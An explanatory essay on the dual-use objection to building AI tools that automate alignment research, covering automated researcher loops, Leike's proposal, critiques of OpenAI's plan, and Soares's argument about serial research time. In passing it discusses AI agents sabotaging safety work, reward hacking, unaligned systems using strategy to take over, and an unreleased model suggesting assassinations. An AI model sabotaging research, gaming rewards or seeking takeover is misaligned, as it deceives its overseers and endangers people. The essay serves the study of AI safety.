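# The dual-use objection to automating AI safety research

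## What the tools do and what the objection claims

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for any purpose. AI developers and independent researchers now build AI systems that do some of a safety researcher's work, partly because they fear that human researchers will fall behind once AI does much of the capabilities research. The dual-use objection is that these protective tools could also cause harm, by speeding up the development of dangerous AI or helping people who would misuse it.

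Alignment concerns whose intentions an AI system follows, not whether those intentions are good. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines it as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a Transformer magazine article on automated safety work, refers to the user's intentions instead, and notes that an aligned system could run a phishing campaign for a scammer.

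Safety research also covers work that does not itself align a model. Guest and colleagues include mechanistic interpretability (using a neural network's weights to work out what algorithms it has learned), tests for dangerous capabilities, and "model organisms", which are models in which researchers deliberately produce a failure so they can study it. A single technique often serves both safety and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Developers have used RLHF both to make models decline harmful requests and to make them better at summarizing text.

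### From paper search to running experiments

The tools differ mainly in how much of the research they do. The most limited ones search the literature and help write up ideas. Transformer reports that current models, given a description and some supervision, can also write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. Before late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, to monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, and to spot attempted misuse.

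Other tools handle a whole task. Petri, an open-source program, simulates adversarial conversations to test whether a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes A3, an agent that retrains language models to remove safety failures with little human help. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) goes further and proposes, runs and scores its own alignment experiments. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set a goal of building a "roughly human-level" AAR. Jan Leike co-led that team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He still aims for what he calls an alignment MVP, a minimal system that does alignment research as well as people do and that people can trust with it.

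Humans still do much of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage of automation in which agents optimize against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor outputs. Humans choose the targets, judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and decide whether a better score reflects better alignment.

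### The experimental loop

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AARs from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five AARs worked on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false). Four other agents first surveyed the literature, and then each AAR repeated four steps.

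1. Propose a method. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranks a few candidates and writes up its choice as a short paper before it has seen any result. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for instance by copying the behavior of a stronger model.
2. Train a model. The agent's program trains a small, freely downloadable language model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
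3. Score it. A separate evaluator runs three to five safety benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never sees, and three tests of general capability.
4. Keep what works. The result and the code go onto a shared forum and leaderboard, where other agents can extend them. The search stops after 48 hours, or earlier if scores level off.

The score for each safety benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

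closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, so a model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agent tries to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method that leaves one benchmark score unchanged gets zero overall.

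Chen and colleagues use capability tests only to disqualify methods, not to raise their scores. They reject a method if the trained model does clearly worse than the original on college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The tests are meant to catch safety training that damages a model, not spillover (gains in general capability that result from safety work), so a method that made the model much better at mathematics would pass.

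The loop is also cheap. An AAR cost about $4 an hour in model use, while human researchers in the same study earned $150 an hour. The AAR's best methods reduced all ten failures that the study covered.

### Four ways a safety tool can be dual-use

The most direct route is to use the tool for capabilities research instead. The loop doesn't require a safety score, and Anthropic's earlier *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how small the change might be. In that experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The setup stands in for humans overseeing AI systems smarter than themselves, so the experiment had a safety purpose, but the agents were working to raise a model's performance on chat tasks. Anthropic then tried their best methods on mathematics and coding. A developer who wanted a more capable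 model could keep the agents, the shared forum and the scoring server, and substitute its own score.

A tool used only for safety work can also produce findings that improve capabilities. Guest and colleagues cite Poli and co-authors, who wrote in a 2023 paper that their work on increasing the amount of text a model can handle at once "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability. Human researchers made that connection, and a tool that produced interpretability findings faster would presumably create more opportunities for such connections. Guest and colleagues doubt that these accidental contributions add much, since so many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

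Sometimes building the tool requires making AI more capable, so the problem arises before anyone uses it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong that argues against this kind of work, gives the example of a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The project aims to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, which is their reasoning about questions with no ground truth to check against, such as those in philosophy. Its proponents expect this to help safety research more than capabilities research. The post questions whether anyone can make models better at one kind of research without making them better at the other.

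Finally, a safety tool can serve people who would misuse AI. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible to users, then used another round to make it more harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester of the version between the two rounds, who posed as an anti-AI radical and got a suggestion to assassinate named leaders in the field. Although no one suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, the case shows an alignment technique working as designed and making a model more dangerous in the wrong hands. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal problem" for cases where the person or organization a system is aligned with wants to do harm.

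### Differential technological development

Critics and defenders of these tools mostly judge them by the same standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he argued that bans on technologies with large commercial potential probably won't fully prevent their development, but that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed that people try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted developments that help attack and defense equally as neutral for security, unless a country that "we identify as responsible" makes them.

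To meet this standard, a tool for automating safety research must speed up safety more than it speeds up danger, which is hard to judge. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that well-informed people often disagree about the same technology, some calling it obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, because he thought it would help against other risks such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He concludes that independent evaluators need to review such classifications regularly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to classify a research tool before building it.

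### The objection as an argument

Written out, the objection has four premises.

1. The tool speeds up AI development in general.
2. Faster AI development adds risk.
3. The gain in safety from the tool does not outweigh the added risk.
4. Better options exist for the same money and effort.

The conclusion is that people who care about safety should not build the tool, or at least should not prioritize it. (The misuse version differs only in premises 1 and 2, where the danger is that the tool gives people with bad aims more useful AI.) The last two premises support the conclusion in different ways. If the tool does more harm than good, that is reason enough not to build it, and the alternatives hardly matter. If it does some net good, the objection depends on the alternatives being even better.

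*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects to speeding up safety-relevant capabilities mainly because other work looks equally promising. Its author is not confident that the speedup does net harm, but calls it a bet that takes on unnecessary risk. The alternatives suggested are studying midtraining (a stage of training between the initial one and the final adjustments) and reducing models' ability to tell when they are being tested. The post opposes making models more capable so that they can do alignment research, but this objection does not cover using existing models for alignment experiments.

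Defenders of automated safety research dispute different parts of the objection. Some doubt that the tools speed up AI development much. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that the timing of particular applications is somewhat flexible, so people can develop protective ones sooner without waiting for general progress. The first appendix of *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) discusses the worry that speeding up any application speeds up AI in general. The LessWrong post responds to a related defense, that outsiders cannot influence such a well-funded field. Its author finds it hard to believe simultaneously that research on these skills is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that no easy gains in capabilities remain.

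Few defenders now deny that faster development adds risk, though Bostrom's case for early superintelligence came close. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, whom the post quotes, would like to avoid bringing dangerous capabilities forward but accept that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They dispute how the risks and benefits are weighed, because they want AI to be able to take over safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones.

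Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, also disputes how the objection weighs the safety gain. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* he describes a world where vast numbers of AI workers advance capabilities while safety work still has to wait for humans. If that is the likely alternative to automating safety research, the safety gain from automation is large. He also rejects the claim that there are better options. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers several alternatives to automation, and Carlsmith finds it "unwise to bank on any of them".

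### A separate worry: work that is wrong or sabotaged

Another criticism, often made alongside the dual-use objection, is that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the agents are not scheming, because much alignment research consists of tasks where errors are hard to detect. Deliberate sabotage would be worse, and Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* lists it among the most serious obstacles to using AI for safety.

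These are doubts about whether the tool works. The dual-use objection applies even to a tool that works perfectly, and may apply with more force, since a reliable automated researcher is more useful to a capabilities team than an unreliable one. The doubts still bear on the objection's third premise, because bad safety research reduces the gain that has to outweigh the risk. The LessWrong post makes both criticisms, and predicts that a lack of trust in automated researchers, more than a lack of skill, will hold back handing alignment work over to them.

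### Refusing to build, publish or fund, and accepting with conditions

Someone persuaded by the objection can act on it in several ways. The most drastic is to refuse to build tools, though the refusal need not cover every tool. For example, a researcher can decline to train models in conceptual reasoning and still let an existing model run alignment experiments.

Refusing to publish keeps findings and code from outsiders, but it does not stop the organization that built a tool from using it for its own capabilities research. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards. They add that this will often be the wrong choice, because secrecy makes it harder for others to check a finding or build on it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announces the release of the AARs' research harness,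 the software that runs the loop, so that others can use it to align their own models.

Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favor alignment work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases the usefulness of AI, in part because companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. They do not argue against funding alignment research, which they call extremely valuable.

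Accepting with conditions means going ahead under agreed restrictions. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* asks dual-use researchers to have their plans red-teamed extensively, with critics looking for ways the work could do harm, and to commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous information. Guest and colleagues would have applicants explain in detail why a project specifically reduces risks, and would then have that explanation red-teamed too.

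## The objection that safety and capabilities research need the same skills

Testing whether a model deceives its users involves much of the same work as making it better at coding. In both cases, researchers write training code, run experiments, work out why some of them failed and decide what to try next. An AI system that can do these things for safety research can probably do them for capabilities research too, so it is hard to build one that can automate only safety research.

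### Leike's concession

Leike raised this problem himself when he proposed the alignment MVP in *alignment mvp*, a March 2022 blog post from his time on OpenAI's alignment team. He argued that alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Because AI systems work faster than people and can try many things in parallel, automation would let an organization turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. He also found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so a model that produced a million mostly poor ideas could still be useful if people could pick out the best.

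One downside he listed was that a system "nearby in design space" to such a system might plausibly speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. He reasoned that experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time much as other machine learning researchers do. By the time an AI system contributes significantly to alignment, AI may already be automating machine learning research in general.

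Leike answered that machine learning research will very likely be automated anyway. He thought the main obstacle was how capable the models were. If so, he argued, work on an alignment MVP wouldn't change the overall rate of AI progress.

This answer accepts that the skills overlap but denies that the overlap matters. It works better for some projects than for others. A team that waits for general-purpose models to improve and then applies them to alignment adds little to AI progress, but a team that trains a model to be a better researcher is working on the obstacle Leike identified, so it can't assume that the overall rate of progress stays the same.

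### Two replies to OpenAI's plan

Later in 2022, OpenAI published an alignment plan based on the same idea. The company would use human feedback to train AI systems to do alignment research better than people, then use those systems to align more capable successors.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique of that plan, uses the phrase "AI research assistant" instead of "alignment research assistant". It argues that anyone is highly unlikely to find a way to build an assistant that helps with alignment research but not with AI research in general. It gives the example of a model trained by OpenAI that helps its alignment team with hard interpretability problems, and asks whether that model could also speed up work in the rest of the company, by how much, and whether the company would use it that way.

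Leike had argued that alignment and capabilities research aren't opposites, since many insights about capabilities also help with alignment. The critic agrees but thinks this makes matters worse, because he or she expects an unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to be much easier to build than an aligned one. An insight useful for both would then bring unaligned AGI closer first. Some discoveries in alignment research would have the same effect, because they would make any kind of AGI easier to build.

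The author also argues that solving alignment probably requires good reasoning about human goals and values, an understanding of advanced machine learning engineering, and skill at handling a process that may be working against the researcher. These abilities differ so much that an assistant with all of them would already be close to an AGI. This argument applies to an assistant that could take over most of the field, but much less to one that only runs experiments or searches the literature.

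Leike claims that automation is coming anyway. The author accepts that if AI assistants are already driving AI progress, people might as well use them for alignment, but this doesn't show that building the assistant does more good than harm. The author thinks a developer could address this problem either by trying to build a system that helps alignment more than capabilities, or by building one that helps capabilities more and using it only for alignment. The second option would take strong security and considerable discipline, because commercial incentives would push the company to use its best research tool for everything.

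*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, from December 2022, focuses on those incentives. It lists six things that must go right for the plan to work. One is that OpenAI uses its assistants mainly for alignment and slows capabilities research when necessary, which the author thinks the plan doesn't adequately address. The author expects companies to use powerful assistants mainly for capabilities research by default, because most of their effort already goes there. According to the post, about 100 OpenAI researchers worked mainly on capabilities at the time and 30 mainly on alignment.

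The author asks whether a tool that tripled research productivity would preserve this balance. If everyone at OpenAI had used it, the company would have had the equivalent of 300 capabilities researchers and 90 alignment researchers, the same ratio as before. If a certain amount of alignment work has to be finished before AI reaches a dangerous level, tripling both efforts makes both happen sooner but doesn't change which happens first. The tool can help alignment finish first only if the company gives alignment a larger share of the tool's use than its share of the staff.

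The author thinks competition makes companies less likely to hold their assistants back from capabilities research, since a company that does so risks losing its lead to a less careful one. The goal of helping alignment can also seem to justify a series of steps that each produce a more capable AI. The author imagines a well-meaning researcher whose assistant doubles the speed of alignment research, and who reasons that a slightly larger model would speed it up tenfold.

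Neither author rejects AI assistance. The first broadly agrees with using assistants for alignment research if people manage the risks carefully. The second calls aligned assistants a reasonable goal and would like more researchers to work out how to get the most alignment progress from them with the least acceleration. The second author also suggests that the two kinds of research might need different skills, since alignment may need theoretical insight and good ways of framing its problems more than it needs experiments. A system suited to that kind of thinking could be better at alignment research than at capabilities research.

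### Replacing a deception score with a coding score

Chen and colleagues' loop shows how close the two uses can be. Suppose a developer takes the version that reduces deception and wants it to produce a better coding model instead.

| Step | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a method | Agents read a literature survey and a leaderboard, rank some candidates and write up their choice | The survey covers coding instead of deception, and the developer may loosen the monitor's rules |
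| Train a model | The agent's program trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor | Nothing |
| Score it | A separate evaluator uses hidden test questions and calculates the closed fraction | Coding problems replace the deception benchmarks |
| Keep what works | Results and code go onto the shared forum, and the search stops after 48 hours at most | Nothing |

The scoring formula works unchanged for coding problems. The developer might drop the rule against copying a stronger model, which exists to make the agents find their own methods. The general capability tests could remain, but no test would detect a method that made the model more deceptive unless the developer kept the old deception benchmarks as a condition for passing.

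Coding is also easier to score than deception. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, points out that developers can check automatically whether a program works. A deception benchmark depends on someone deciding what counts as deception, and on the assumption that a model that behaves well in the test will behave well elsewhere.

A version of this kind of loop already exists for capabilities research. Field describes a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some code, trains a model, looks for possible improvements, keeps or discards the change and starts again. This supports the objection because it confirms that the same kind of loop serves both purposes. It also supports Leike's answer, because capabilities researchers didn't need a safety team to give them the idea. Someone could also turn Karpathy's loop into a safety tool by adding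 a deception score.

The example shows that the software would also work for capabilities research, but not that the agents would do equally well at it. Companies have spent years and a great deal of money making models better at coding, whereas fewer people have looked for ways to reduce deception. A half-hour training run on a small model may therefore reveal little about coding that the companies don't already know. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, and testing it there would cost money.

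### Shared weaknesses in judgment and reasoning

Clear scores make the coding example easy. Much alignment research has no such scores, but *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that capabilities research needs many of the same skills. It says current AI systems are bad at AI research because they are poor at working out what is true, handle messy conceptual questions badly and do unreliable work when there is no ground truth to check against. It says they are bad at alignment research because they can't reason well without ground truth and are bad at philosophy. These are largely the same weaknesses, so a developer who fixed them to improve alignment research would probably help capabilities research too.

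Defenders of automating safety research partly confirm that it needs the same skills as capabilities research. Greenblatt and Stastny say that an AI must be good at AI research, among other things, before it can take over safety work.

The post's author doubts that training a narrower skill would answer the objection, since being good at messy reasoning about one subject may depend on general abilities that apply to others. Training models on logic problems has also improved their scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. Asking models to reason step by step likewise helped with a much wider range of tasks than one might expect from such a simple instruction.

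Even if a method improved only a model's skill at philosophy, other developers could still learn from it how to improve the kinds of reasoning they care about. The author adds that developers may need only vague details of a technique to reproduce it, so keeping the full method private might not prevent this.

The author treats philosophy as the most promising exception, because skill at it is less likely to help automate AI research and would probably be quite useful for alignment. But it may not be possible to improve this skill separately. Training a model on difficult philosophical arguments might make it better at messy conceptual thinking in general, and the author questions whether a model could be good at philosophy without being good at such thinking.

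Some skills are risky for a different reason: whether they help or harm people depends on the aims of the AI that has them. The post discusses a proposal by Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, to make AI systems better at strategy. Such systems might recognize that recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones) is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. But Dai warns that if the systems weren't aligned, better strategy could help them take over.

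Ordinary alignment work also has this problem. The author's example is reducing reward hacking, where an AI scores well without doing the task properly. An agent that no longer cheats on its experiments is easier to use for safety research and for any other research.

The author says they would change their mind if they saw successful examples of narrow improvement, where developers made language models better at one skill and no more general mechanism could do the same for other skills. A developer can easily measure whether a model that gets better at philosophy also scores better on research tasks. It is harder to show that nobody could adapt the technique to other skills, since one failed attempt doesn't rule out a later success.

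The author is not confident that the work does net harm, and is also unsure whether handing alignment research over to AI is a good idea. They are more confident that the dual-use risk is real and deserves more public debate.

### How much follows from shared skills

Two fields can need the same skill and still gain very different amounts when AI speeds it up. Suppose, as an invented example, that conceptual reasoning takes up 60% of the time on an alignment project and 20% on a capabilities project, and that a new model halves the time this reasoning takes. A ten-week alignment project would then take seven weeks and a ten-week capabilities project would take nine, so alignment would save three times as many weeks. If the percentages were reversed, capabilities research would save more.

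The argument from shared weaknesses is stronger than this example in one respect. If poor reasoning is the main thing holding back both fields, better reasoning could speed both up a great deal, not just save some time in each. But the post relies on examples and resemblances, and doesn't estimate how much poor reasoning holds back either field. Its evidence about logic training shows that skills can spread from one domain to another, but not how much improvements in philosophy would help a capabilities team.

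The total effect also depends on whether capabilities teams use the tool and what they would have used without it, neither of which can be inferred from the overlap in skills. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has written that people should expect "incidental capabilities progress from safety research" to be a small part of the total, although *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this as an example of a dangerous argument. Someone can accept that the skills overlap and still agree with Christiano that the incidental progress is relatively small.

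### What AI researchers fear about automated research

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In his own account of the interviews, Field says the concern is that capabilities could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee, steer or govern them.

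Seventeen participants expected AI to progress gradually from helping with programming to working more independently and eventually making scientific discoveries. One said that a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine learning research. An automated safety researcher has to be good at coding, so on this view it would already have most of the skills of a capabilities researcher.

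The interviews also partly support the worry about incentives. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. In ten interviews, Field and colleagues found the argument that computing power is limited, so a company that uses more of it to serve customers has less for its own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that made this calculation would have a strong reason to use a good research tool on its own top priorities.

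But Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced models, not about safety tools alone. Someone could fear automated AI research and still think that a tool for reducing deception contributes almost nothing to that research, or even that such a tool is the best protection against its dangers. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore supports the claim that automating AI research is risky, but it is only weak evidence of how much safety tools contribute to that risk.

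The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part, most of them recruited in ways likely to favor people already interested in the subject. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops (several on related topics), and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The participants also disagreed about whether automation would lead to runaway progress. By Field's count, 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that AI improvements would keep feeding into further improvements, so at least 11 both had such doubts and counted automated AI research among the most serious risks.

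## The objection that faster progress uses up time safety needs

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a tool can make things worse even if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, and so seems to pass the test of differential technological development. Some research takes a certain number of years however many people work on it. If a tool brings dangerous AI closer, researchers lose some of those years, and finishing more work of other kinds doesn't make up for them.

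### Soares's model

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) replies to researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but say that it advances alignment more. Soares has heard people describe the trade as two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because the units aren't interchangeable.

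To show why, he supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but within each chunk every step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't shorten the 25 years.

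If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the 25-year chunks with a year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but also brings AGI two years closer, they have only 24 years for those chunks. Soares calls the loss of two years "a death sentence" because researchers would fail even after finishing 90% of the person-years early.

Soares treats the difference between parallel and serial research as a matter of degree. He thinks work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. In his view, work that needs a new theory of minds or optimization is more serial, and much alignment research is in between. The work of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers is near the parallel end, because several agents test separate methods at the same time.

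It isn't always obvious in advance which research is serial and which is parallel. One commenter on Soares's post points out that interpretability has serial parts too, such as working out how to interpret the dominant type of language model. Another notes that researchers may need the results of parallel work before they can tell which serial problems matter.

Soares mainly criticizes people who do capabilities work at companies such as OpenAI and justify it by its benefits for alignment. He doesn't oppose alignment research, which he calls humanity's biggest hope, and he accepts some risk of spillover. He feels much more positive about theoretical research that might advance capabilities, partly because the alignment progress it brings is more serial. By the same reasoning, an automated research tool would be easier to justify if it sped up theory than if it only increased the number of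 experiments.

### How much faster serial research would have to go

Soares's model leaves out the possibility that AI could shorten the 25-year chunks themselves. The following figures extend his model and are not his own. If automation costs some years but makes serial research faster throughout, the chunks finish in time when

speedup ≥ 25 / (26 − years lost)

| Years lost | Years left | Speed that serial research needs |
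|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | Normal speed |
| 2 | 24 | 25/24, or about 4% faster |
| 5 | 21 | 25/21, or about 19% faster |
| 10 | 16 | 25/16, or about 56% faster |
| 20 | 6 | 25/6, or slightly more than four times as fast |

A 4% speedup is therefore enough to make up for a loss that is fatal in the original model. Even ten lost years would be acceptable if AI made serial research twice as fast. But if AI can't speed up serial research, no amount of help with the parallel work makes up for losing more than one year.

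The formula assumes that the speedup starts immediately, but AI good enough to help with theory may arrive only when little time remains. Suppose researchers work at normal speed until then and five times as fast afterwards. The faster period would need to last three months if they have 24 years in total, or two and a quarter years if they have 16. Soares expects "a handful of years if we're lucky" between early AGI and the deadline, which may or may not be enough.

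It also matters whether AI can speed up every step. If 17 of the 25 years consist of steps that AI can't shorten, researchers will miss a 16-year deadline however quickly they do the rest.

### Whether AI can speed up serial thinking

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, argued in a comment under *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023), a post about AI companies' responsible scaling policies, that it was "quite doable" for human-level AI systems to speed up theoretical work by a factor of 5 to 10. Adding people to a theory team helps little when each idea depends on the last, but an AI that thinks much faster than a person can work through the same sequence sooner. In Soares's model, this speedup would cut each 25-year chunk to between 2.5 and 5 years.

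Greenblatt was less sure about larger gains. He expected AI to make research done in software more than 30 times faster, but was not confident that theory would speed up as much. His main example was the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. As he understood it, the team's method produced many fairly straightforward mathematics problems, and solving them all quickly would speed up its work enormously.

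*Thomas Kwa's Shortform* says that AIs that solve a task are usually much faster than humans, which is some evidence for Greenblatt's premise about speed. Kwa co-wrote a study by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He explains that METR's "time horizon" is the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work alone. But the measurements cover tasks that take people hours, and provide little evidence about whether an AI could replace 25 years of work in which researchers have to discover what the right question is.

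Another commenter made this objection to Greenblatt directly. They expected AI to speed up some kinds of research much more than others, and the most important kinds least. AI could quickly produce evidence and fix narrow problems, but the main difficulty would be deciding what to ask. They also doubted that people could absorb a month of theoretical progress in a day. If the AI instead absorbed the results and chose the next direction, people would no longer be supervising the work closely enough for their safety measures to apply.

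Greenblatt and this commenter disagreed more about what a 5 to 10 times speedup would achieve than about the figure itself. The commenter said such a speedup "doesn't seem implausible", provided researchers spend most of their time on well-defined problems that don't need frequent redirection. They thought this might be true of ARC but was less often true of MIRI. Greenblatt replied that a problem doesn't have to be well-defined for people to judge the finished work.

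Soares bases his doubts on the history of science. He thinks theories such as general relativity usually need someone to spend years rebuilding the relevant concepts. Some fields also form around subtly wrong ideas. A new generation then learns enough from those ideas to understand the problem but is still young enough to find a different approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares argues, they won't fit into five years, however large the field becomes, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

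This history concerns human researchers, and part of it may not apply to AI. A generation of scientists takes decades to replace because people need years of education and then have long careers, whereas a developer can train a new model in much less time. But a new model trained on the existing literature could learn the field's mistakes.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a related weakness. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Similarly, a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Until they do, running the same model faster may not provide the fresh viewpoint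 that Soares thinks a new generation brings.

Greenblatt also suggests doing less of the serial work before powerful AI arrives. Researchers would only make human-level AI systems trustworthy, then have those systems work out how to align more capable ones. A commenter on Soares's post describes a similar idea, "alignment escape velocity", in which current methods are always good enough for current AI, and that AI helps develop methods for the next systems before anyone builds them. If this works, nobody has to finish a complete theory by the original deadline. But Greenblatt's critic suspected that making human-level AI trustworthy would take the same basic understanding as aligning something smarter, in which case the 25-year chunks of serial work would still have to come first.

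### Whether building dangerous AI is serial too

Soares's model treats the arrival of AGI as a date and doesn't describe the work that leads to it. A commenter asked whether building AGI also requires long stretches of serial work. If it does, parallel capabilities work would hardly bring the date forward, and a project that produced some as a by-product would leave safety research almost as much time as before.

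The claim that safety work is more serial than capabilities work predates Soares's post. Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) discusses whether faster growth would help people build "friendly" AI, meaning AI that is safe for humanity. Growth would produce more researchers for both friendly and unfriendly AI, but he thought unfriendly AI probably needed "less serial depth of research". In his view, developers could assemble it from many separate pieces and make more use of raw computing power. Katja Grace's *Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarizes his argument and attributes the difference to safety work relying more on insights that build on one another.

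Yudkowsky presented this as a likely hypothesis. In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano objected that the overall argument depended on a very long list of claims and was unlikely to hold. Yudkowsky replied with odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems that parallelize less well than work on unfriendly AI. An answer to a later forum question, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, cites a podcast interview in which Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety research parallelizes less well.

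Capabilities research has some serial parts. As Trammell explains, training runs consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. A company with more computing power can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to finish each one sooner. A million automated researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how much this limits AI progress.

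Experiments on alignment run into the same limits. An AI that thinks ten times as fast can plan the next training run sooner but can't make the current one finish earlier. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore most plausible for theory done without experiments, which is also the work Soares most wants to protect. If AI can do that kind of theory, automation would weaken Soares's objection where it matters most, but the objection remains if AI can only run experiments.

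### Laws, treaties and other work that takes calendar time

Some preparations for powerful AI, such as developing norms and ways of governing the technology, aren't research. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from how far away they are. A safety technique may arrive before a dangerous system in both a fast world and a slow one, but the slow world leaves more time for these preparations, which are already under way.

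Wei Dai gave a numerical example in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and people do 10 units a year on the unsafe kind but only 1 on the safe kind. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, safe AI is a twentieth finished when unsafe AI arrives, so growth doesn't change the balance between them. But with growth, people lose about 65 years in which something else could have changed that balance. Dai accepted that growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but didn't think this would make up for the lost time.

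The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* applies this argument to making AI better at safety research. It lists several efforts that need time: campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising alignment technique, and developing technology to verify how others use computing power. Bringing dangerous AI closer gives each of these projects less time to succeed, which is like removing workers from all of them.

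Comments on Soares's post add two more cases. Programs that recruit talented students take years to produce results, and so would efforts to make human researchers more intelligent. The commenter who raised the second idea thought highly enhanced adults were possible within 30 years, which wouldn't help if AGI came first.

AI could still help with part of this work, such as designing verification hardware or comparing drafts of a law. But a legislature also has to hold hearings and votes, and countries negotiating a treaty have to decide what they will accept. Suppose a treaty takes two years of technical work followed by six years of negotiation and ratification. If AI made the technical work ten times as fast, the treaty would take 6.2 years instead of eight. That saves 1.8 years, so if the same AI brought the danger two years closer, there would be less time to spare than before.

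AI might also help with the politics. The LessWrong post argues that this is unlikely to benefit people campaigning for a pause, because the leading companies would have the most computing power and the best models, perhaps including unreleased ones. The companies could use these to argue for their own position, which would probably not be a pause. The post doesn't test this prediction about who gains from AI persuasion. The prediction applies less to verification technology, where a better design could help even if companies also had better lobbyists.

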